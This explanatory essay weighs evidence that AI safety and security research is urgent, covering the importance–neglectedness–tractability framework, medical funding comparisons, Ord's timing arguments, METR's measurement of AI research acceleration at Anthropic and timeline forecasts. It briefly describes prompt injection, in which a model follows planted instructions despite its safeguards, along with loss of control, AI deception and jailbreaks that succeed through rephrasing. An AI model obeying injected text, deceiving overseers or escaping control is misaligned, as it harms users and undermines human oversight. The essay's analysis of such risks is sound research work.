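# Evidence for Treating AI Safety and Security as an Urgent Research Field

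## What does it mean to call AI safety and security research urgent?

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing unintended or severe harm. AI security research aims to protect AI systems from attack and misuse, and to protect other systems from attackers who use AI. Universities, companies and government institutes do both. World leaders meeting at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 asked for a regular scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They sort the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with weapons), malfunctions (from invented facts to systems that nobody can control) and systemic risks (harms from wide use across society, such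 as job losses).

Many people who fund or do this research call it urgent and say there is too little of it. The word "urgent" tends to combine several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### Safety, security and the ground they share

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to read X-rays. If the system misreads a scan because of a blemish in the image, the hospital has a safety problem. If someone tampers with the training data so that the system learns to give skewed diagnoses, the hospital has a security problem. The two problems differ in whether anyone intended the wrong diagnosis, though the patient may get the same one either way.

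Intent changes which defences work. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it on arrival. If the numbers differ, noise has damaged the message. The checksum is useless against someone who deliberately rewrites the message, because the attacker can compute a new one for the altered text. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. Safety researchers can often treat failures as accidents that don't adapt to the defence, while security researchers have to assume an opponent who studies the defence and looks for gaps in it.

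In practice the two fields soon overlap. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, describe small stickers that make an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. They place this attack under robustness, a branch of AI safety that also covers unintended failures, such as those that occur when a model meets conditions unlike those of its training. The same weakness might cause the system to misread a stop sign splashed with mud.

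Prompt injection also involves both safety and security. An attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them, sometimes despite the safeguards its developers trained into it. Lin and colleagues treat this as a security breach that causes a safety failure. Attacks on safety-trained models also led Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) to argue for handling safety and security together in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. The two disciplines had developed somewhat separately for years.

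Bengio and colleagues don't draw the boundary by intent. In their glossary, a system is safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malfunction or malicious misuse, and security is resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Using a chatbot to help make a pathogen is therefore a safety problem by their definitions and a security problem by those of Lin and colleagues. The British government has moved towards Lin and colleagues' usage. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and explained in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the new name better fitted its focus on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. But the institute's *Our Research Agenda* also includes a classic safety topic, systems that take harmful action without meaningful human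 oversight.

Labels affect what gets studied and any count of the field. Experts told Axios in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that a narrow definition might leave out ethical concerns such as bias. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs a research tracker, a dataset that classifies publications by subject. It counts work on malicious inputs to AI systems as safety research but leaves out the use of AI to detect computer intrusions, so its figure omits a good part of AI security research.

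### Four claims that travel together

Someone who calls this research urgent usually has four things in mind:

1. The possible harm is large.
2. Too little work is going on.
3. More work would help.
4. The work must happen soon.

A problem's importance is how much good solving it would do. Its neglectedness is how few resources it receives, usually judged against its importance. Its tractability is how much of it a given increase in resources would solve. Urgency, in the strict sense, is how much value work on the problem loses if people do it later instead of now.

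The first three terms come from a framework for choosing between causes. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a research project on where to give money. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the same factors scale, neglectedness and solvability, and in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* multiplies them to estimate the good that one more person or dollar would do. None of the three measures how soon a problem needs work. 80,000 Hours calls problems that combine them well "pressing", and such problems may be able to wait, although the word is easily taken to mean "urgent". Timing matters indirectly, since the organisation advises looking at where resources are heading as well as where they are today.

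An important or neglected problem is not necessarily urgent. Suppose astronomers discover a mountain-sized asteroid that will hit the Earth in 300 years. Research on deflecting it would be about as important as research can be, but it would not be urgent, because a team that started in 50 years would still have ample time and probably better rockets. If the impact were ten years away, the research would be just as important, but it would also be urgent because every lost year would do damage. A pebble that will burn up in the atmosphere is neglected, since research on it receives no resources, but this neglect harms nobody.

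Research can also be urgent without being neglected. Each month mattered for vaccine research in the spring of 2020, even though it was attracting a great deal of money and many people.

Tractability is the claim that people most easily forget. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which it estimates causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, though only a tiny number of institutes study why it happens. One reason for this neglect is that many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve, so low spending may be sensible. 80,000 Hours accepts more generally that neglect is a good sign for a newcomer only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons.

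Arguments about AI can go wrong in the same ways. If safety papers make up a small share of all AI papers, that bears on the second claim, but it gives no reason to think that the harm is large or that a paper written in 2030 would do less good than one written now. A test in which a model helps with a cyberattack bears on the first claim, but it doesn't show how many people already work on defences. All four claims matter to a funder deciding whether to move money from other causes to this one today, because weak evidence for any one of them can outweigh strong evidence for the others.

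### Urgent research and urgent regulation

People also jump from saying that research is needed now to saying that rules are needed now. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act before the evidence on a risk is firm or wait until action may come too late. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

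The dilemma is milder for research than for regulation, because an unnecessary study wastes its budget and its researchers' time, while a bad law binds everyone it covers and may be hard to repeal. Uncertainty about the size of a risk also weakens the case for any particular restriction but strengthens the case for studying the risk. One can therefore consistently hold that the evidence supports urgent research but does not yet support regulation.

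The US government has taken roughly this position. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* proposes both removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and investing in interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) noted that part of the money would go through a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. One of them, Joe O'Brien, welcomed this and asked for more work on problems that industry neglects, such as what happens when many AI agents interact.

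Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to taking the separation too far. They argue that evidence has to be actively sought, and that a government demanding a very high standard of proof before it acts may systematically neglect some risks. In the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, they note, calls for better evidence served to delay regulation and protect industry. They propose that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks.

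This argument has some force because companies hold much of the relevant information. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep it proprietary. A legal duty to report incidents could bring out data that no university could collect, so rules of that kind are close to being part of the research. Rules that limit what a company may build or sell need a separate argument.

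### What can serve as evidence

Researchers and advocates draw on a handful of indicators. Most of them can bear on only one or two of the four claims.

| Indicator | What it records | Claim it can bear on |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Papers that a tracker classifies as safety or security research | Too little work is going on |
| People and money | Staff and spending in the field | Too little work is going on |
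| Incidents | Events in which an AI system caused harm; some databases add near misses | The harm is large |
| Tests of AI systems | What a model can do, or does under pressure, in controlled conditions | The harm could be large; with repeated tests, more work would help |
| Security records | Software flaws and real attacks | The harm is large; if attackers are gaining ground, the work must happen soon |
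| Forecasts | Expected dates and probabilities of future abilities or harms | The work must happen soon; the harm could be large |
| Expert judgement | Surveys and joint assessments | All four, at second hand |

Tractability has the weakest support here. 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest of its factors to score, because scoring it requires guessing about the future rather than measuring the present. Repeated tests provide partial evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks designed to draw harmful output from AI systems have become more difficult, although users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Work on safeguards has evidently helped, but the trend alone does not show how much the next doubling of effort would help.

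The indicators also cover some risks far better than others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future abilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. One such risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. A database of past incidents would contain no such event whether or not the future risk was serious, so the absence of one is weak evidence about that risk.

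### Who argues for urgency and who doubts it

Some of the most prominent calls for urgent safety research come from people who build AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can stop the technology's progress but people can still steer it. He calls for faster work because AI capabilities are advancing more quickly than research into how the systems work. Such research is urgent in the strict sense, because an explanation of how a model works is worth most if it arrives before people depend on the model. Amodei's commercial interest in the premise that progress will continue is a reason to check that premise, though not to dismiss it.

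In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, that nobody should feel sure, and that planning need not wait for certainty. On this view, the sensible response is a portfolio of work suited to different arrival dates, and only some of that work would be urgent.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and found much work on faults in present systems, such as errors caused by noisy data. They agree that safety questions are increasingly urgent, but they object to basing the field's case on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They argue that this framing may exclude researchers with other motives and lead people who reject predictions of such a catastrophe to oppose safety measures altogether.

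Others doubt the size of the danger or its timing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records disagreement among its contributors about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and whether existing safeguards will be adequate. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030. Someone who expects a plateau can accept that the problem is important and neglected, and that more research would help, but still see no reason to hurry.

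## How is a research field judged to be neglected?

Judging whether a field is neglected requires comparing its size with what more work could achieve. 80,000 Hours does this by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. Medical researchers have a more direct method. They compare the amount of research on each disease with the ill health it causes.

### The formula

The good that one more person or dollar would do is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours splits the estimate into three fractions.

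| Factor | Question | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | How much good would it do to solve the problem? | good done / % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | How much of the problem would more resources solve? | % of the problem solved / % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How much would one more person or dollar add to what is already there? | % increase in resources / extra person or dollar |

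Multiplying the three fractions gives the good done per extra person or dollar. "% of the problem solved" cancels because it is the denominator of the first fraction and the numerator of the second, as does "% increase in resources", which is the denominator of the second and the numerator of the third.

As an invented example, suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 100 units of good, that a 1% increase in staff solves 0.1% of the problem, and that 400 people work on it. One more person increases the staff by 0.25%, which solves 0.025% of the problem and does 2.5 units of good. The formula gives the same result (100 × 0.1 × 0.25).

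*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that the organisation used to score tractability qualitatively and then redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, which made the mathematics clean.

### Why the next person counts for less

People tend to take the best opportunities first, so 80,000 Hours expects each addition to a field to achieve less than the one before. Mass immunisation of children, for example, is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, which leaves less for a new donor to do.

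80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. If so, each doubling of a field's workforce solves the same share of the problem. Growing from 400 people to 800 achieves as much as growing from 800 to 1,600, although the second step takes twice as many recruits. The share solved rises with k × ln(R), where R is the number of people already working on the problem and k is a constant. The value of one more worker is the slope of that curve, k/R, so it is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field.

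If the field in the example grows from 400 people to 1,100, the next recruit increases the staff by 0.09% instead of 0.25%, and does about 0.9 units of good instead of 2.5. The value of one more person falls by a factor of 1,100/400, or 2.75.

This holds only if the estimates of importance and tractability haven't changed. If researchers learned that the problem was 2.75 times as important as they had thought, or if better methods made each percentage point of growth 2.75 times as productive, the next recruit would be worth exactly as much as before. So a headcount alone can't show that newcomers have become less valuable to a field.

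Growth from 400 people to 1,100, a factor of 2.75, is also small by the standards of this method. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale, on which a factor of ten equals two points, so this growth lowers a field's score by less than one point. In its example, global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, and factory farming, which receives under $100 million, differ by about seven points. 80,000 Hours considers two problems a close call if their total scores differ by three points or fewer. Someone who ranked AI safety far above other problems when it had 400 people would therefore have little reason to change the ranking at 1,100.

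The result also depends on whom one counts. 80,000 Hours usually counts only people who are deliberately working on the problem, because counting accidental help proved impractical. This choice matters a good deal for AI, where engineers who train a chatbot to stop inventing facts are reducing a safety problem even if their company only wants to keep its customers. 80,000 Hours adjusts for such work in its estimate of tractability, because doubling the dedicated effort will solve less if commercial teams have already tried many of the promising ideas.

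Estimates of importance and neglectedness must also cover the same problem. Someone who adds up the harm from every kind of AI failure and misuse, but counts only the researchers who study human extinction, will make the field look more neglected than it is.

### How medicine compares research with need

Health researchers have a common unit of harm, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), equal to one lost year of healthy life. A disease's total is the years people lose by dying early plus the years they live with the disease, weighted by how disabling it is.

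*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia et al., 2011) compared what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, spent on each of 29 common conditions in 2006 with the condition's burden in North America in 2004, measured in DALYs. The 2004 figures were probably the most recent that officials had when they set the budget. A condition with twice the burden of another received, on average, 37% more money. Burden explained 33% of the variation in funding, slightly less than the 39% in an earlier analysis of the 1996 budget.

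The regression also predicts each condition's funding from its burden. AIDS received $2.9 billion, about $2.5 billion more than predicted. Depression received $335 million, $719 million less than predicted, and injuries and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each fell short by more than $600 million.

"Expected" here only means typical of how the NIH funds conditions with a similar burden, so the method can't show whether the whole budget is too small. The result for a single disease can also depend on the model. Perinatal conditions, which affect babies around the time of birth, appeared overfunded by $297 million in the main analysis. They appeared underfunded by $194 million in a second model, which set expected funding at zero for a disease with no burden and included hospital stays and charges.

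Habit seems to be a large part of why funding follows disease burden so loosely. In *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021) looked at 46 diseases and found that burden in 2019 explained 29% of the variation in that year's funding, while funding in 2008 explained 88%. Diseases whose burden had grown the most did not necessarily get larger funding increases. Ballreich and colleagues suggest that officials and researchers who have invested years in a disease may argue for keeping its budget.

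Money also draws research towards the diseases of rich countries. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared the number of publications on 111 conditions with the global burden of each. Burden explained none of the distribution of publications, but the potential market for treatment predicted it. Within individual countries, researchers published more on the diseases that affected their own population. Global research therefore follows the needs of rich countries, which publish far more than poor ones.

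Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* that the diseases that cause the greatest burden in rich countries have ten times as many papers per DALY as those found almost only in poorer ones. But they also warn against expecting research to be exactly proportional to burden. For example, medicine already has solutions for some complications of pregnancy, but women die because they can't get them, so more biomedical research would not help them much.

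The mismatch between research and disease burden can shrink without any change in research. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, linked 8.6 million papers to 16 categories of disease and compared each category's share of papers with its share of disease burden, measured in DALYs. The overall gap halved between 1999 and 2019. When they recalculated the gap with the research shares frozen at their 1999 values, it shrank almost exactly as much. The burden of communicable diseases had fallen, while the distribution of research had hardly changed.

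*Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* is more favourable, reporting that research has become more than twice as responsive to domestic disease burden since 1990. Both findings can be true, because researchers may respond more to their own country's diseases while the world's papers remain concentrated on the problems of rich countries.

### What AI lacks for the same exercise

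Nobody can yet draw up such a comparison for AI, mainly because there is no agreed measure of burden. No accepted unit covers a pensioner losing her savings to a cloned voice, a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, and the possibility that a future system might escape human control. 80,000 Hours has tried to build a common scale for global problems in general. In its table, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point counts as equivalent to saving a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such conversions "extremely uncertain" and very sensitive to people's values, including how much they care about future generations. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of its burden.

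Medicine also has shared categories. Schmallenbach and colleagues could match papers to disease burden because librarians label medical articles by disease and a separate international project estimates the DALYs for each disease. AI research has no equivalent pair of catalogues that sort papers and measured harm by the same types of failure.

Even a good unit and good categories would leave out harm that hasn't happened yet. Medicine has the same problem with new infections, and the World Health Organization (WHO) handles it by asking experts. *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Si Mehand, Millett et al., 2018) describes how 24 experts drew up the 2017 list of diseases in urgent need of research. They first cut 18 candidates to 13. Each expert then compared the 13 on criteria such as how easily the disease spreads between people, and a computer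 program combined the scores using weights that a different group had chosen. Six diseases scored clearly higher than the rest. The other diseases' scores overlapped too much to rank them, so the experts settled the rest of the list in a further round of structured voting.

One criterion was whether vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures already existed, which is close to asking whether a disease is neglected. Removing this criterion or doubling its weight made no notable difference to the ranking. This may be because the list was meant from the start for diseases without adequate countermeasures, so the candidates differed little in that respect and their order depended on the danger they posed.

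WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* also lists "Disease X", which stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. WHO included it to encourage research that would be useful whatever the pathogen turned out to be. WHO's later *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) involved more than 200 scientists and covered 1,652 pathogens, mostly by looking at whole families of viruses.

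AI safety could borrow this approach more easily than the DALY. But the experts in 2017 noticed that the diseases with the most support had all recently caused major outbreaks. A panel on AI would probably be similarly biased towards whatever had just been in the news.

### Objections to the reasoning

The 1/R rule assumes that each extra worker solves a little more of the problem. But some problems bring almost no benefit until they are fully solved. A vaccine that is 90% developed protects nobody, and if developing it takes a fixed amount of work, the last scientist to join contributes as much as the first. Critics of the framework put some AI safety research in this group. They argue that if a powerful system with slightly wrong goals is as dangerous as one with badly wrong goals, research that gets the goals mostly right may be worth little.

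The rule can still partly hold when nobody knows how much work a problem needs. 80,000 Hours gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as certainly solving 10% of it. Suppose a breakthrough could take anywhere from a hundred to a hundred thousand years of work, and each doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Then every doubling adds the same chance of success, so expected returns are logarithmic. This argument no longer applies once researchers have a fair idea of how much work remains. It also isn't needed for all safety research, since a safeguard that blocks some attacks is useful even if it doesn't block all of them.

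Adding people to a small field may also bring increasing returns. Early researchers work out which questions are worth asking, build shared tools and train newcomers, which can make the five-hundredth person more productive than the fiftieth. Similarly, a laboratory that has just received a large grant for computing time, but has nobody to use it, will get more out of its next hire than it would have before the grant. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns might increase when a field is very small, but thinks this is more common within organisations than across whole fields. Nobody seems to have measured how returns change as the field of AI safety grows.

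Who joins a field may matter more than how many people already work in it. 80,000 Hours itself estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, which is much larger than the factor of 2.75 in the example. Someone unusually good at AI security might have more impact in a crowded part of that field than in an empty part of another.

Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hard, as with ageing. The medical evidence eases this concern somewhat, because if funding mostly repeats that of a decade earlier, a small budget is weak evidence of whether experts think progress is possible. For AI, one can ask more directly whether somebody else has a reason to do the work. Companies have good reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but less reason to pay for research that mainly benefits competitors, bystanders or people not yet born. Low spending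 on such research is therefore weaker evidence that it would fail.

The most basic criticism is that a separate estimate of neglectedness is unnecessary. The resource terms cancel when the three factors are multiplied, so anyone who knows all three already knows how much good an extra dollar would do, and could have estimated that directly. A charity that knows what a bed net costs and how many deaths it prevents doesn't need to know the world's total spending on malaria. On this view, the amount already spent is one of many things that affect tractability, along with political opposition and the difficulty of the science.

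80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates make sense where the data exist, but in original research nobody knows how long a discovery will take. "How much of the AI safety problem would another $1,000 solve?" is almost impossible to answer, while people can at least guess at "How much would we solve by doubling the field?" Splitting the estimate into parts is useful if people guess better about the parts than about the whole. That is plausible, but it is a claim about human judgement and can't be proved with algebra.

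The criticism is harder to answer when someone defines a problem narrowly to suit the conclusion. For example, probably nobody works full-time on the safety of AI agents that file Portuguese tax returns. Adding one person to a field of zero is an infinite percentage increase, so the formula breaks down. 80,000 Hours limits this problem by assuming that any problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise, and it warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. A claim that some part of AI safety is "completely neglected" should therefore come with an estimate of how much that part matters.

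### When would AI safety stop being neglected?

Some well-informed people had begun to say that AI safety was no longer neglected, or soon wouldn't be, and others disagreed. In 2023, members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, discussed on an online forum what each side would accept as a test.

One answer judged neglect by the absolute size of the effort. On this view, a field that wasn't neglected would look like the US military establishment or the effort against climate change. Governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, perhaps tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and laws alone, and there would be backup plans in case the main ones failed. The world would also be at least plausibly on course to deal with the problem.

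Another participant proposed a relative test, comparing AI safety with work on extreme biological risks such as engineered pandemics. The discussion put annual spending at very roughly $300 million for AI safety in 2022 and $1 billion for the biological risks. Suppose AI safety is ten times as promising when importance and tractability are combined. By the 1/R rule, an extra dollar would then do equal good in both fields if AI safety received ten times as much money, or $10 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, an extra dollar would still do ten times as much good in AI safety, but the participant thought a talented person with moderately stronger skills in biology should already choose that field. For someone who considers AI safety a hundred times as promising, the threshold for choosing biology on skills rises to $10 billion, and the threshold for equal good rises to $100 billion.

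| Test | AI safety spending per year |
|---|---|
| A moderate advantage in skills favours biological risks, if AI safety is 10 times as promising | $1 billion |
| An extra dollar does equal good in both, if AI safety is 10 times as promising | $10 billion |
| A moderate advantage in skills favours biological risks, if AI safety is 100 times as promising | $10 billion |
| An extra dollar does equal good in both, if AI safety is 100 times as promising | $100 billion |
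| Effort comparable to climate change or the US military | hundreds of billions of dollars |

The thresholds differ so much partly because they measure different things. The participant who proposed the relative test added that AI safety might still be extremely neglected in absolute terms at $10 billion a year. The multiples of 10 and 100, which almost entirely determine the result, were also personal judgements. The test was based on spending on biological risks staying the same, so anyone applying it now would need new figures for both fields.

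Others in the discussion distrusted spending as a measure of neglect. One wanted to see whether media attention would lead more than a few hundred people to act, and pointed out that even Covid-19 had not made governments prioritize preventing engineered pandemics. Another suggested that AI safety would stop being neglected once promising solutions were on the way and likely to arrive in time. The objection was that this measures success, and a field can be failing with many people working in it or nearly finished with very few.

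## Why might the work be worth more now than later?

If a month of AI safety research will achieve as much in 2032 as it does today, a funder loses nothing by spending the money elsewhere first, even if the field is neglected. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes five effects that change what a month of work is worth. One favours waiting, and the other four favour starting early, but mostly for work that prepares a field rather than for research on a specific danger.

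### Ord's five effects

The reason to wait is nearsightedness: the further away a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the main danger, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by waiting until she knew more, even though she made no mistake.

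The need for course setting, or working out what a field should do, is a reason to act early. It is most valuable at the start because a field heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues. Ord gives the example of a movement that trains many specialists in one risk when it should be developing people with more general skills.

Self-improvement is also worth more when it starts early, because someone who learns a skill sooner has more years to use it. Ord counts lasting improvements to organisations, such as better management or a lower chance of collapse, as self-improvement.

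Growth means using labour now to have more of it later, for example by investing money or recruiting people who will recruit others. If a movement grows by 20% a year, one member becomes about 95 after 25 years, which is close to Ord's suggestion that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work. But after four years, one member has become only two. Ord also warns that fast growth may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

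Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. No number of builders can put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Research with many such stages has to start early, since adding people at the end won't make up for lost years. Ord was least sure about this effect. The examples he knew from business suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on the field's growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading AI researchers said 2050. With 25 to 35 years to go, it made sense to build the field first and leave most of the direct research for later.

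The same reasoning leads to different advice when a dangerous capability is near. If it is four years away, researchers can predict fairly well what it will look like, and new recruits have little time to recruit anyone else. Ord anticipated this, writing that the best career advice might shift over the decades from movement building to specialist technical work.

Some direct research is useful early in any case. Ord accepts that it can show whether a risk is credible and make the subject respectable to other academics. Readers on the EA Forum, which reposted the essay from the Global Priorities Project, added that a movement needs to do real research to attract people who want to do it, and that people learn things by trying that they can't learn by planning.

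Ord later added another reason, which he credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and if it arrives early, few people will have worked on it, so each piece of work will count for more. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger arrives in 2030, after 1,000 person-years of research, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 2040, after 10,000. If returns diminish logarithmically, an extra person-year is worth ten times as much in the 2030 case, or 10 units compared with 1. A person-year worked now helps in both cases, so its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 units. A person-year worked in 2035 helps only if the danger arrives in 2040, so its expected value is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units.

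Nearsightedness could reverse this result. If it made all present work only a tenth as useful as later work, the value of present work would fall to 0.28 units. But that discount was meant for a danger decades away. If it applies only to the 2040 case, present work is worth 2.08 units, still more than twice as much as waiting.

One reader of the essay objected to a similar argument, saying that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves harder ones for everybody else, so the effects cancel out. This objection holds if everyone knows when the work will be needed. They don't, so working early is a useful hedge, because work planned for 2035 would come too late if it were needed in 2030.

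### A programme that takes six years

Suppose a laboratory starts a research programme in December 2026 with three two-year steps. It might first develop a way to detect deception in AI models, then test it on many kinds of model, then build it into the systems that companies use. Each step depends on the results of the one before, so the programme ends in December 2032.

| Dangerous capability arrives | Start in December 2026 | Start in December 2027 |
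|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 2 years late | 3 years late |
| Middle of 2033 | 6 months early | 6 months late |
| Start of 2040 | about 7 years early | about 6 years early |

A year's delay would make the programme finish too late only if the capability arrives between December 2032 and December 2033. Someone confident that it will arrive in 2040 could wait about seven years, learn more in the meantime and still finish in time. Someone confident that it will arrive in 2030 is already too late to start the programme, and would do better with projects that take less than four years or produce something useful after each step.

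An earlier deadline raises the value of short projects but can make long ones worthless, so it doesn't make all research more urgent. A funder who doesn't know the date has reason to pay for both, much as Ord recommends in *Broad Timelines*.

### How fast is AI improving?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff there from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 people and examined data on unreleased models. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

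METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

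Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The recent period may also look fast because the earlier one was unusually slow.

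Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

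Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

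The width of METR's range matters a good deal for planning. A capability that would have taken eight more years at the old pace would arrive in early 2033 at 1.3 times that pace, just after the six-year programme ends. At twice the pace it would arrive at the end of 2030, two years before the programme ends, and at three times the pace in the summer of 2029. These dates assume that the pace stays constant from now on. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

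Progress can also be fast while present danger is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the forecasts are about

People often compare forecasts of "when AI arrives" that concern quite different events.

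In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in a video essay that AI as good as the best people at AI research was a couple of years away, and possibly only months (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He also predicted that month that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, a forecast that The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026) repeats.

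The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. He meant a rapid burst of AI improvement that would produce systems better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the earliest dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the project's forecasters changed their dates after METR's report.

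| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best people at AI research | A couple of years away, possibly months |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown |
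| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

The gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 may therefore not be a full ten-year disagreement, because a system could outperform every expert before anyone had built the machines and reorganised the workplaces that full automation would probably need. Patel could also be right even if Erdil's 20% is accurate.

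Different research also has different deadlines. Methods for supervising AI systems that do AI research have to be ready by the time companies start to rely on those systems, which could be soon on any of these forecasts. Research on mass unemployment might not be needed until much closer to 2040, the date in Erdil's forecast.

The forecasts also depend partly on METR's measurement. One AI Futures forecaster, Eli Lifland, moved his median date for AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and the group named METR's report as its biggest single source of evidence. Citing both as evidence for urgency therefore partly counts the same data twice. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. He adds that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027 or if it fails when AI takes longer.

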